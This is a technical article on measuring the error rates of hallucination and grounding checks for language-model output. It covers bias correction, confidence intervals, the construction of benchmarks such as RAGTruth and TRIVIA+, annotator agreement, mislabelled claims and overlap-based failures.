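The two kinds of error cancel out only when u = r ÷ (a + r), which in the worked example is a base rate of 33%. At lower base rates, false flags outnumber missed errors, so the check makes the model look worse than it is, while at higher base rates it makes the model look better than it is.

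This explains a result that Godbole and Jia report for TofuEval-MediaSum, a collection of interview summaries. According to human labels, one summarising model made unsupported claims 19.7% of the time. The estimate was 11.7% with GPT-4-turbo and 33.2% with MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small trained verifier, although their balanced accuracies on this dataset are nearly equal, at 68.5% and 68.8%. Their error rates give break-even points of about 6% for GPT-4-turbo and about 40% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The true rate lies between these points, so GPT-4-turbo underestimates it and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates it.

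Such errors can mislead people who compare models or decide whether a task still needs work. On the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels about whether the difference was statistically significant for an average of 26% of pairs of systems, and Bespoke-MiniCheck for 20%. Neither check reversed the direction of a significant difference.

Solving the equation for u gives a correction:

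u = (f − r) ÷ (1 − a − r)

For the worked example, this is (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and point out that it still works when the base rate changes, because a and r are each measured within one class. A developer can measure them on a test set where half the claims are unsupported, then correct results from a system where only 5% are unsupported, provided the check has the same error rates on both.

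### When the correction breaks down

The correction needs a check that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If a and r add up to 100%, the check flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 100%, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

The formula can also return a negative number. If the example check flagged only 90 of 1,000 claims, the estimate would be (0.09 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or −1.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. A zero produced this way means the check raised no more flags than expected from false flags alone, so some claims may still be unsupported.

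A more common problem is that we don't know r exactly. Suppose the 10% comes from 200 labelled supported claims, so its standard error is about 2 points. If the true value is 8%, the corrected estimate rises from 5% to 7.6%, and if it is 12%, the estimate falls to 2.2%. The false rejection rate therefore needs the most careful measurement when unsupported claims are rare.

Checks that miss most errors cause the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In the paper's illustrative calculation, if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the judge raises false alarms. If the judge flags nothing, only human labels can put a limit on the true rate.

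Error rates can also differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. These judges marked answers as right or wrong rather than checking them against a source, but a grounding check that is more accurate on one model's style would cause the same distortion.

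Godbole and Jia's results on grounding are mixed. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on one model's claims in RAGTruth and used them to correct the estimated rates of unsupported claims for five other models. The average error in the estimates fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points on answers to web questions but grew on the other three parts of RAGTruth. The results were worst when they measured the error rates on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the fewest unsupported claims. Fewer than 1% of the claims in its news summaries were unsupported, too few to show how often the check misses them, and the average error for the other models rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Tuning the threshold worked better than the formula in these tests.

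### One set of citations, five unsupported rates

Goo and colleagues show how much a published rate can depend on the check. They collected answers with citations from four open language models, each working on its own and with the prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. They then used five checks to test whether each cited passage supported its sentence. When the models worked on their own, the most lenient check marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest, DeBERTa-NLI, marked roughly 14% to 18%. Both checks were applied to the same answers, so two papers reporting 3% and 18% might be describing equally reliable systems.

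On a sample of 300 citations, the researchers measured how far three of the checks agreed about each class. For citations that a check flags, this is:

agreement on flags = 2 × citations both flag ÷ (flags by one check + flags by the other)

Agreement on supported citations was 0.90 to 0.96, but agreement on flags was 0.27 to 0.30. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with 5 in common. The two checks gave the same verdict on 92% of the citations, mostly because both accepted nearly everything. Agreement on flags is imprecise with so few flags, and the 95% interval for this pair is 0.08 to 0.50.

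Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to false rejections, because DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims on SciFact. DeBERTa-NLI probably rejects too many of the deployed citations as well, but it can't be rejecting 75% of the supported ones. At that rate, it would flag about three quarters of any collection in which most citations are supported, and it flagged only 18% of the 300. Putting its SciFact error rates into the correction gives an impossible unsupported rate of about −260%. Without human labels for the deployed citations, nobody can tell whether 3% or 18% is closer to the true unsupported rate.

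False acceptance rates transfer just as badly. The researchers set AttrScore's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsupported pairs in one test set, where the passages came from elsewhere in the same paper. At that threshold, it caught 37% of 71 SciFact claims that people had labelled as unsupported and whose passages were on the right topic. To catch 90% of those claims, the check would have had to flag about 46% of the deployed citations. An error rate therefore depends on both the check and the kind of claim it was measured on, and a report should name both.

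### Errors over a whole answer

Some systems withhold a whole answer if the check flags any claim in it. If the check has a false rejection rate of 10% per claim and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims passes with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the system withholds about 65% of such answers. To withhold only 10% of them, the check would need a false rejection rate of about 1% per claim.

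Assuming that errors on an answer's claims are independent gives a pessimistic estimate. If the check always flagged either all of an answer's claims or none of them, the system would withhold only 10% of the supported answers. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, because an unusual style or a difficult source affects several claims at once. The best way to find the answer-level rate is to measure it directly on whole answers.

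False acceptances are rarer for whole answers than for single claims, partly because of false flags on good claims. If one of the ten claims is unsupported, the answer passes only when the check misses that claim and accepts the other nine, which happens about 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.9⁹). The check still misses the unsupported claim 20% of the time. In most of those cases, a false flag on another claim stops the answer, but a reviewer who looks only at the flagged sentence may then release the answer with the error still there.

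Errors in the estimated rate of unsupported content also grow when whole summaries are counted instead of individual claims. For one model on TofuEval-MediaSum, people found 19.2% of the claims unsupported and GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3%, a gap of 13 points. Godbole and Jia report that people found at least one unsupported claim in 49.0% of the summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged at least one in 19.2%, a gap of 30 points.

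### How many labelled claims are enough?

The precision of each error rate depends on the number of claims in its class. In the worked example, the false acceptance rate comes from only 50 claims, even though the test set has 1,000. The normal approximation, q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) ÷ n), is a common way to put an interval around a proportion q from n claims, but it fails for small samples. For example, if a check makes no errors on 50 claims, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known to be zero.

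A check that makes no errors on 50 claims could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. A check with a 6% error rate has a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of making no errors on 50 independent claims, so the result only just rules out that rate at the usual 5% level. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 claims without an error.

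Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is:

[ q + z²/2n ± z√( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

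With these intervals, a report on the example check could read: "The check accepted 10 of 50 unsupported claims (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%) and flagged 95 of 950 supported claims (10%, 8% to 12%)." Readers can calculate every other measure from the four counts. Narrowing the first interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 250 unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported, people would have to label about 5,000 random claims to find that many.

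These formulas assume that claims are independent, but claims about the same document are not. A check that misreads a table may get every claim about that table wrong. If the check were always right or always wrong on all of a document's claims, 50 claims from five documents would give no more information than five claims. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding a term for the correlation between results from the same document. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones. When they are three times as large, 900 claims give about as much precision as 100 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were also too narrow in small samples.

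Another method is to resample whole documents, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combines with the correction formula. Each round draws 82 papers at random from the study's 82, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the share of cases that the classifier counts as positive. It also draws new error rates for the classifier, to reflect the limited number of labelled examples behind them, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds form the interval.

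A corrected estimate is less precise than the raw share of flags, because it inherits the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is:

variance of u ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − u)² r(1 − r)/mₛ + u² a(1 − a)/mᵤ ] ÷ (1 − a − r)²

Here n is the number of claims checked, and mₛ and mᵤ are the numbers of labelled supported and unsupported claims. With 1,000 checked claims and 100 labelled claims of each class, the estimate in the worked example is 5% ± 8.6 percentage points. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false rejection rate. Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels would assign about 164 of the 200 labels to supported claims, narrowing the margin to about 7 points.

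If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen claims and ignored the check, the margin would be about 3 points. The correction beats plain labelling only when the judge is accurate and the base rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. For a system that makes few unsupported claims, labelling a random sample is usually a better way to spend the money.

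The check can still help a little. Fiedler got the most reliable results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

u = unsupported share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the labelled sample)

Suppose 5% of 200 labelled claims are unsupported, and the check flags 15% of that sample but 13.5% of all claims. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate should come down by the 1.5-point difference multiplied by a weight λ, which depends on how informative the check is. For the example check, λ is about 0.29 and the estimate becomes 4.6%. For a useless check, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays near 5%. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type are biased if the labelled claims have a different base rate from the rest. Drawing the labelled sample at random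 from the system's own output avoids this bias.

### Estimating the base rate in use

Cho and colleagues describe a field test that shows how hard it can be to find the base rate of hallucination in a working system. Human assessors read 2,265 answers from a Korean financial service and marked 960 as errors of some kind, including outdated sources and answers that needed trimming. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. If the same share held for all 960, about 495 would be hallucinations, or 21.9% of all the answers.

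The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of the 960. If assessors had picked the most suspicious ones, the true figure would be lower. It would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 contained hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them did. The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 answers nobody marked contain no hallucinations. For each 1% of these that do, the true figure would be about 0.6 percentage points higher.

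The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. The 224 cases include 11 refusals to answer when the documents contained the answer and 21 answers that missed the point of the question, and these are not necessarily unsupported claims. Excluding them lowers the estimate to about 19%. The estimate is also a rate per answer, and the rate per claim will be lower if answers contain several claims.

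Inspecting a random sample of the unmarked answers would have removed the largest assumption. The same design works for a grounding check: people label a random sample of its flags and a random sample of its acceptances, then weight the labels. Suppose people label 100 flags and 100 acceptances from the worked example and find 30 unsupported claims among the flags and 1 among the acceptances. Without weighting, the check appears to have rejected 70 of 169 supported claims (41%) and accepted 1 of 31 unsupported ones (3%). Both rates are badly wrong because flags are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Each labelled flag represents 1.35 claims in the full set, and each labelled acceptance represents 8.65. With those weights, the false rejection rate is 10% and the false acceptance rate is 18%, close to the true 10% and 20%. The false acceptance estimate still depends on a single missed claim,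 so a usable estimate would need many more labelled acceptances.

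## How are test sets built, and how far can their labels be trusted?

Measuring both error rates requires labelled examples of supported and unsupported claims. Supported claims are easy to find, because most of what a good model writes follows from its source. Unsupported claims are scarcer, and how a test builder obtains them affects how hard the test is and how well its results carry over to real use.

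### Three ways to obtain unsupported claims

The most realistic way to build a test set is to run models on real documents and have people look for errors in the output. This is slow when the models are good, because errors are rare. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports that in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained anything unsupported, against 51.2% for the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Builders can get more errors by using weaker models or by picking out suspicious answers beforehand, but the test set then looks less like a good system's output.

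A second way to build a test set is to prompt a model to make errors. For HaluEval, a set of 20,000 short answers, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the wrong answers. This is cheap, and builders can ask for the kind of error they want to study. But some labels may be wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model may fail to produce the error it was asked for, and that an answer meant to be correct may contain an error nobody requested.

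The third way is to edit supported claims by rule, for example with a program that swaps numbers, names or dates. The builder then knows what changed, but an edit doesn't always make a claim unsupported. The savings leaflet supports "A 3% charge applies on surrender in year 4", and it still supports the claim if the program changes 4 to 2. Edits can also be too easy to spot, as with "The policy earns a guaranteed 87% a year", which a check can reject without using the leaflet.

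Some newer pipelines combine prompting with controlled edits. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) gave language models nine recipes for turning a supported claim into an unsupported one. One recipe merges two sentences so that one subject performs the actions of both. Another turns a forecast into a fact, changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Expert annotators examined 100 of the training examples and agreed in 95% of cases that the error was valid, so even a careful pipeline may get about one label in twenty wrong.

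### Synthetic and natural errors

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, separately on HaluEval, RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. HaluEval's errors are synthetic, while the other two datasets contain errors that models made unprompted. The model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The researchers conclude that synthetic errors are easier to detect and make benchmarks misleading.

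F1 exaggerates the contrast, because it rises with the share of bad answers. That share is 50% in HaluEval and 35% in TRIVIA+, and the published results imply about 18% in the RAGTruth test set. The AUC does not depend on the share:

| Detector | HaluEval (prompted errors) | RAGTruth (natural errors) | TRIVIA+ (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
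| LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned model detected the prompted errors very easily, presumably because it had learned how GPT-3.5-turbo writes when told to be wrong. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with several fresh answers to the same question, also did much better on HaluEval. This may be because a deliberately wrong answer differs from what a model would normally write, whereas a natural error can turn up again in the fresh answers. But the judge, which had seen no training examples, did slightly worse on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. The origin of the errors isn't the only difference between the datasets. HaluEval's sources are also much shorter, averaging about 340 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth and 9,300 in TRIVIA+.

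Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with trained checkers. Their best model had a balanced accuracy of 93.5% on their own synthetic test set when it only had to separate faulty claims from sound ones. On FRANK, a set of model-written summaries whose errors people had annotated, it scored 77.2%, slightly above GPT-5's 76.5%. They rebuilt the synthetic test with the same error recipes but had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the errors. The checker's score for naming the exact type of error fell from 92.3% to 81.5%, so some of its skill was specific to the models that had written its training errors.

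Synthetic errors are useful for testing whether a checker detects a specific change, such as a different digit, because natural examples of that change may be too rare to test on. They are a poor basis for comparing a checker trained on similar errors with one that wasn't.

### The main collections

LLM-AggreFact, RAGTruth, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) and TRIVIA+ come up repeatedly in work on grounding checks. LLM-AggreFact originally combined ten datasets, and *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* records the later addition of RAGTruth as the eleventh.

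| Collection | Size | Tasks | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 11 datasets; about 13,000 test claims in the original ten | Summaries, answers to questions, Wikipedia claims | Supported or unsupported | Those of the component datasets |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses from six models | Question answering, summarisation, turning data into text | Unsupported words, in four types | Human labellers |
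| FaithBench | 660 summaries from ten models | Summarisation | Consistent, benign, questionable or unwanted | 11, mostly specialists in hallucination detection |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 answers from three models | Question answering, often over long documents | Four labels for each sentence | 18 fluent English speakers |

LLM-AggreFact excludes datasets with deliberately inserted errors. Nearly all of its claims are unedited model output, apart from one dataset of claims written by people. It gives the same label to claims the source contradicts and claims the source neither supports nor contradicts because, as *MiniCheck* notes, contradictions are rare in the benchmark.

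RAGTruth separates claims that contradict the source ("conflict") from claims the source doesn't address ("baseless information"), and divides each group into evident and subtle cases. For the leaflet, "The guaranteed rate is 2.5%" would be an evident conflict, and "The policy will earn 4.2% a year" might count as a subtle one, since it turns an illustration into a prediction. "The provider has sold savings policies since 1998" is evidently baseless. A subtle baseless claim would be a reason the leaflet doesn't give, such as "The surrender charge covers the provider's costs". RAGTruth's six models date from 2023, and its few GPT-4 errors are weak evidence of how a check would perform on output from today's models.

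FaithBench was designed to be hard. Bao and colleagues ran five automatic detectors on summaries of short passages and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The best detector they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7% in October 2024. Detectors that disagree can't all be right, so this selection partly explains the low scores. The scores don't show how the same detectors perform on ordinary summaries.

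FaithBench's "benign" label covers additions that the passage doesn't support but that a reader would accept from general knowledge. When Bao and colleagues scored the detectors, they counted only the "questionable" and "unwanted" cases as hallucinations. Their scoring therefore penalizes a strict grounding check for correctly flagging an addition that is true but unsupported.

Chen and colleagues used a different filter for TRIVIA+. They took questions and documents from five existing datasets and had a large commercial model answer the questions. They kept those where its answer shared few words with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1), then collected answers to those questions from two smaller models. The filter raised the share of unfaithful answers to 35%. It may also have removed subtle errors, which can leave most of the reference wording intact. However, the detectors'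 AUC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap.

TRIVIA+ has the longest sources of the four, up to 94,000 characters, and every detector had a lower F1 on long ones. Between sources under 1,000 characters and those over 5,000, the judge's F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.621 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.725 to 0.504. But the share of unfaithful answers also fell, from 40.0% to 27.8%, which lowers F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. The judge's overall results on TRIVIA+ imply a false acceptance rate of 18% and a false rejection rate of 29%. With those rates at every length, its F1 would still drop from about 0.73 to 0.64, nearly the whole observed fall. The same calculation explains less than half of the fine-tuned model's fall, so that model probably does get worse on long sources. Its training left out the longest 16% of the examples.

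Published scores on these collections go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues' paper appeared in May 2026, but their judge was a 2024 model. In Bai and colleagues' tests on six of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, GPT-5 had the highest average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes), at 85.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and o3 at 84.8%. Those figures aren't comparable with the 79.5% balanced accuracy that led on all eleven datasets in November 2026, because the metric and the number of datasets differ.

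### How well do annotators agree?

Labelling is hard even for trained people. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected several labels for every sentence. In the first round of labelling, two annotators labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. In the second, after the weakest annotators had left the pool, three annotators labelled each sentence and the majority decided. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three people who are each right 77% of the time will be right about 87% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

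Agreement on TRIVIA+, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46. This statistic extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. FaithBench used another relative, Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Bao and colleagues found that agreement between annotators was 0.75 for summaries labelled either consistent or unwanted, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class. They measured this after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first, independent round, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. Discussion can correct oversights, but agreement measured afterwards doesn't show how often two people would choose the same label on their own.

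Even experts often mislabel claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims with known labels, taken from long research reports. Working unaided, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If annotators make this many mistakes, some of the labels in published benchmarks must be wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such labels in 1,749 claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. Checking every claim by hand would have taken too long, so they narrowed the search:

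1. Four language models judged each claim and gave their reasons. In 40% of cases, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges examined the reasoning in those cases. One looked for missing parts, another for a mismatch between reasons and verdict, and the last for unsound steps. The reasoning passed all three tests for 344 claims.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 claims and decided whether the model was right and whether the case was open to debate.

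Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous claims, together about 16% of the collection. In the other 68 cases, the original label was right and the model was wrong. They warn against applying the 16% figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the claims. One filter removed claims that can't be understood without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". In a separate trial on 100 claims per dataset, only 15 of the RAGTruth claims passed this filter.

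Missing context was the main problem in 38% of the ambiguous claims, vague or ambiguous wording in 30%, outside knowledge in 20% and numerical precision in 10%. In one case, the source called a football club "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils". Readers who know that this is Manchester United's nickname will accept the claim, but others may not.

Seo and colleagues put the corrected and unambiguous claims into one set, ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones, with their original labels, into another, GrayFacts. The table shows the macro F1 of some of the nine models they ranked, with ranks in brackets.

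| Model | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

After the correction, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place, behind three larger models it had previously outscored. Few-shot prompting also changed scores. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached 88.7 on ClearFacts, the highest score in the study.

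Models score far below chance on GrayFacts, and Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label borderline cases differently. Much of the shortfall also comes from how the claims were selected. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if at least one language model disagreed with its label, so similar models will tend to disagree with it too. Most of the models, when prompted without examples, accepted 75% to 95% of these claims, so most of the original labels must have been "unsupported". A low score on GrayFacts therefore mainly shows that a model is more lenient than the original annotators.

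ClearFacts has a milder form of the same bias, which human review limits but doesn't remove. Seo and colleagues corrected labels only where a model's verdict differed from the label, so any mistake shared by the annotators and all four models remains. They left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar errors.

The corrections reduced the number of unsupported claims from 869 to 693 and raised the number of supported claims from 872 to 897. The change was largest in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, where unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo accepted 71% of the claims labelled unsupported in this dataset, but some of those claims were probably mislabelled and GPT-4-turbo was right to accept them.

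A little algebra shows how much such mistakes matter. Let e be the share of claims labelled unsupported that the source actually supports, and let a and r be the check's true false acceptance and false rejection rates. If the check's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, then:

measured false acceptance rate = (1 − e)a + e(1 − r)

When e is 10%, a check that wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones will appear to accept 27% of the unsupported claims. A nearly perfect check, with both error rates at 2%, will appear to accept about 12%. Wrong labels therefore inflate the measured error of good checks most, which may partly explain why the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact all score close to 80%.

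When a language model supplies the labels, its errors are correlated with those of the check being tested, which can greatly inflate the check's score. Chen and colleagues had an LLM judge relabel the TRIVIA+ test answers, with 74.9% accuracy. They then tested a second judge that used the same prompt plus three examples. The second judge's F1 was 0.929 against the LLM's labels and 0.692 against the human labels.

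### Claims that draw inferences

Many of the ambiguous cases involve inference, which a plain supported-or-unsupported label handles badly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, separate sentences that restate the source from sentences that infer, explain or evaluate. They had GPT-4 write conversations based on supplied texts, and annotators labelled 2,516 sentences. For sentences that go beyond restating the source, the annotators answered up to three questions, which Tang and colleagues based on the legal treatment of circumstantial evidence:

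1. Could a reasonable person believe the statement? If not, it is misleading.
2. Does the source support it? If not, it is speculative.
3. Is it the only reasonable conclusion? If so, it is unequivocal, and otherwise it is reliable.

In one example, the source states that a shop admits only people who are over 21 or accompanied by an adult. The sentence "This policy helps prevent underage customers from accessing their products" is an inference that the earlier labels, such as "baseless" or "subjective", didn't fit well. Similarly, "The surrender charge discourages customers from cashing in early" is a reasonable inference with some basis in the leaflet, so it could count as reliable. "Most customers keep the policy for at least five years" is speculation.

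Asking the questions in order, instead of choosing directly among all the labels, raised agreement from 91.5% to 96.2%. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so they can't be compared with the kappa of 0.46 on TRIVIA+.

The annotators found no support for 13.9% of the sentences that restated facts, and they judged 64.8% of the inferences, explanations and opinions to be misleading or speculative. A detector trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 45.3% on restated facts and 11.2% on the second group, which suggests that training on factual errors doesn't prepare a detector to catch bad inferences. GPT-4 seemed to do better on inferences, with an F1 of 66.0% against 46.8% on restated facts, but a detector that flagged every inference would score about 79%, because most of them are unsupported.

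How much inference a test set should allow depends on the application. Tang and colleagues would accept reliable statements from a general assistant but require unequivocal ones in medicine, law and trading. The stricter standard seems right for answers about a savings policy, at least for rates, charges and conditions.

### A recipe for a domain test set

A published benchmark can help someone choose a few checks to try, but the errors in their own documents may differ. A test set for one domain needs both a random sample of the system's own output and a set of contrast pairs. The sample shows how often each kind of error occurs, and the pairs show whether the check detects specific changes that may be rare in the sample. Results for the two should stay separate, since the pairs contain far more unsupported claims than real output does.

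Building a test set starts with written labelling rules and examples. The rules should define what counts as one claim, how much inference to allow, and what outside knowledge annotators may use. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms but not facts about particular people, dates or events. If an article mentions only "Docter", annotators label a claim that he is Pixar's chief creative officer "Not Mentioned", even though he holds that post. The rules should also cover rounding and degrees of certainty. After a trial on about 30 claims, the rule writers can revise any rules that annotators interpreted in different ways. FaithBench's trial of that size showed that the annotators didn't know enough about European sports to label many of the sports summaries.

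Each contrast pair consists of two claims that differ in one respect only:

| Supported by the leaflet | Unsupported | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The guaranteed rate is 1.5% a year. | The guaranteed rate is 4.2% a year. | Which rate the claim gives |
| A 3% charge applies on surrender in year 4. | A 3% charge applies on surrender in year 6. | The condition |
| The illustrated rate includes bonuses that might not be paid. | The illustrated rate includes bonuses that will be paid. | The degree of certainty |

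The same person or model should write both the supported and the unsupported claims. If people write the supported claims and a model writes the unsupported ones, a check can tell them apart by style. Annotators should also label the pairs without knowing the intended answer, because an edit may not have had the intended effect.

A check should get credit for a pair only if it classifies both claims correctly. A check that accepts everything gets half the claims right but none of the pairs, and a coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right. If a check accepts 20% of the unsupported claims and rejects 10% of the supported ones, and the errors are independent, it will get 72% of the pairs right (0.8 × 0.9).

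Two annotators should label every claim independently, and a third person should settle disagreements. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per claim, so two labels for each of 500 claims would take roughly 67 hours. Software can help by showing the source sentences closest in meaning to the claim, as Bao and colleagues' tool did, but annotators still need the whole source to notice a dropped condition. The third person should be able to mark a claim as ambiguous. Results for ambiguous claims should be reported separately, since they will also occur when the check is deployed.

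Agreement statistics should use the labels annotators assigned before any discussion. Both the percentage agreement and a chance-corrected figure are useful, because either can mislead alone. If two annotators agree on 85% of claims, Cohen's kappa is 0.70 when each calls about half of the claims unsupported, but 0.17 when each calls only 10% unsupported.

One part of the test set should stay unused until the prompt, threshold and model are final. The set should be split by source document, so that claims about the same leaflet don't end up in both parts. Chen and colleagues split their data this way, but they chose the thresholds for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT using the test answers, which they acknowledge may make those F1 scores optimistic. For public benchmarks, keeping part of the data private also protects against models that have seen the answers in training. Google DeepMind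 (2025) keeps part of its FACTS benchmarks private, and the data science platform Kaggle holds those questions and runs the tests.

The last test is to hide the sources and try to predict the labels from the claims alone. *MiniCheck* notes that entailment datasets written by people are known to contain accidental clues to the labels. In a set about savings policies, for instance, the word "guaranteed" might appear mostly in unsupported claims. A simple word-based classifier or a language model shown only the claims can find such clues. With 200 claims, half of them unsupported, accuracy above about 57% is unlikely to be luck. A language model may also recognise false claims from general knowledge, so a high score from one does not by itself show that the wording gives away the labels.

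The surest way to remove these clues is to vary the source as well. Suppose a second leaflet gives a guaranteed rate of 4.2% and an illustrated rate of 6%. The second leaflet supports the claim "The guaranteed rate is 4.2% a year", but the first doesn't. For the claim about 1.5%, the labels are reversed. Each claim appears once as supported and once as unsupported, so a check that ignores the source can't score more than 50%.

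## Why do checks reject faithful paraphrases and accept near-copies?

A check that relies on shared wording will reject supported claims that use new words and accept unsupported claims that reuse the source's words. In the savings leaflet, surrender before year 5 incurs a 3% charge. The table shows two wordings of this fact, each with a false version that differs by one word. Overlap is ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that appear in the leaflet.

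| Wording | Claim | Label | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | A charge of 3% of the policy's value applies on surrender before year 5. | Supported | 1.00 |
| Copied | A charge of 3% of the policy's value applies on surrender after year 5. | Unsupported | 0.85 |
| Reworded | Cashing in during the first four years costs 3% of what the policy is worth. | Supported | 0.14 |
| Reworded | Cashing in after the first four years costs 3% of what the policy is worth. | Unsupported | 0.14 |

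Trained checks don't count word pairs, but their scores may still depend partly on overlap. A simple model of such a check is:

score = (1 − w) × m + w × o

Here o is the overlap, w is its weight, and m is the check's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the source supports the claim's meaning. Suppose m is 0.7 for the supported paraphrase and 0.3 for the false copy, so it falls on the correct side of 0.5 for both. Once w exceeds about 0.36, the false copy gets the higher score, and no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the copy.

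### Shared wording is a useful but unreliable clue

A detector can learn to rely on word overlap with the source because overlap often predicts the right label. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), on answers to financial questions, cites earlier work on the same documents in which the median faithful answer shared 54.5% of its word sequences with the source and the median hallucinated answer 33.8%. In the paper's own data, most false answers were correct answers with one targeted edit, and the averages were much closer, at 32.1% for faithful answers and 27.1% for false ones. A detector that relied on overlap would lose most of its advantage on such edits.

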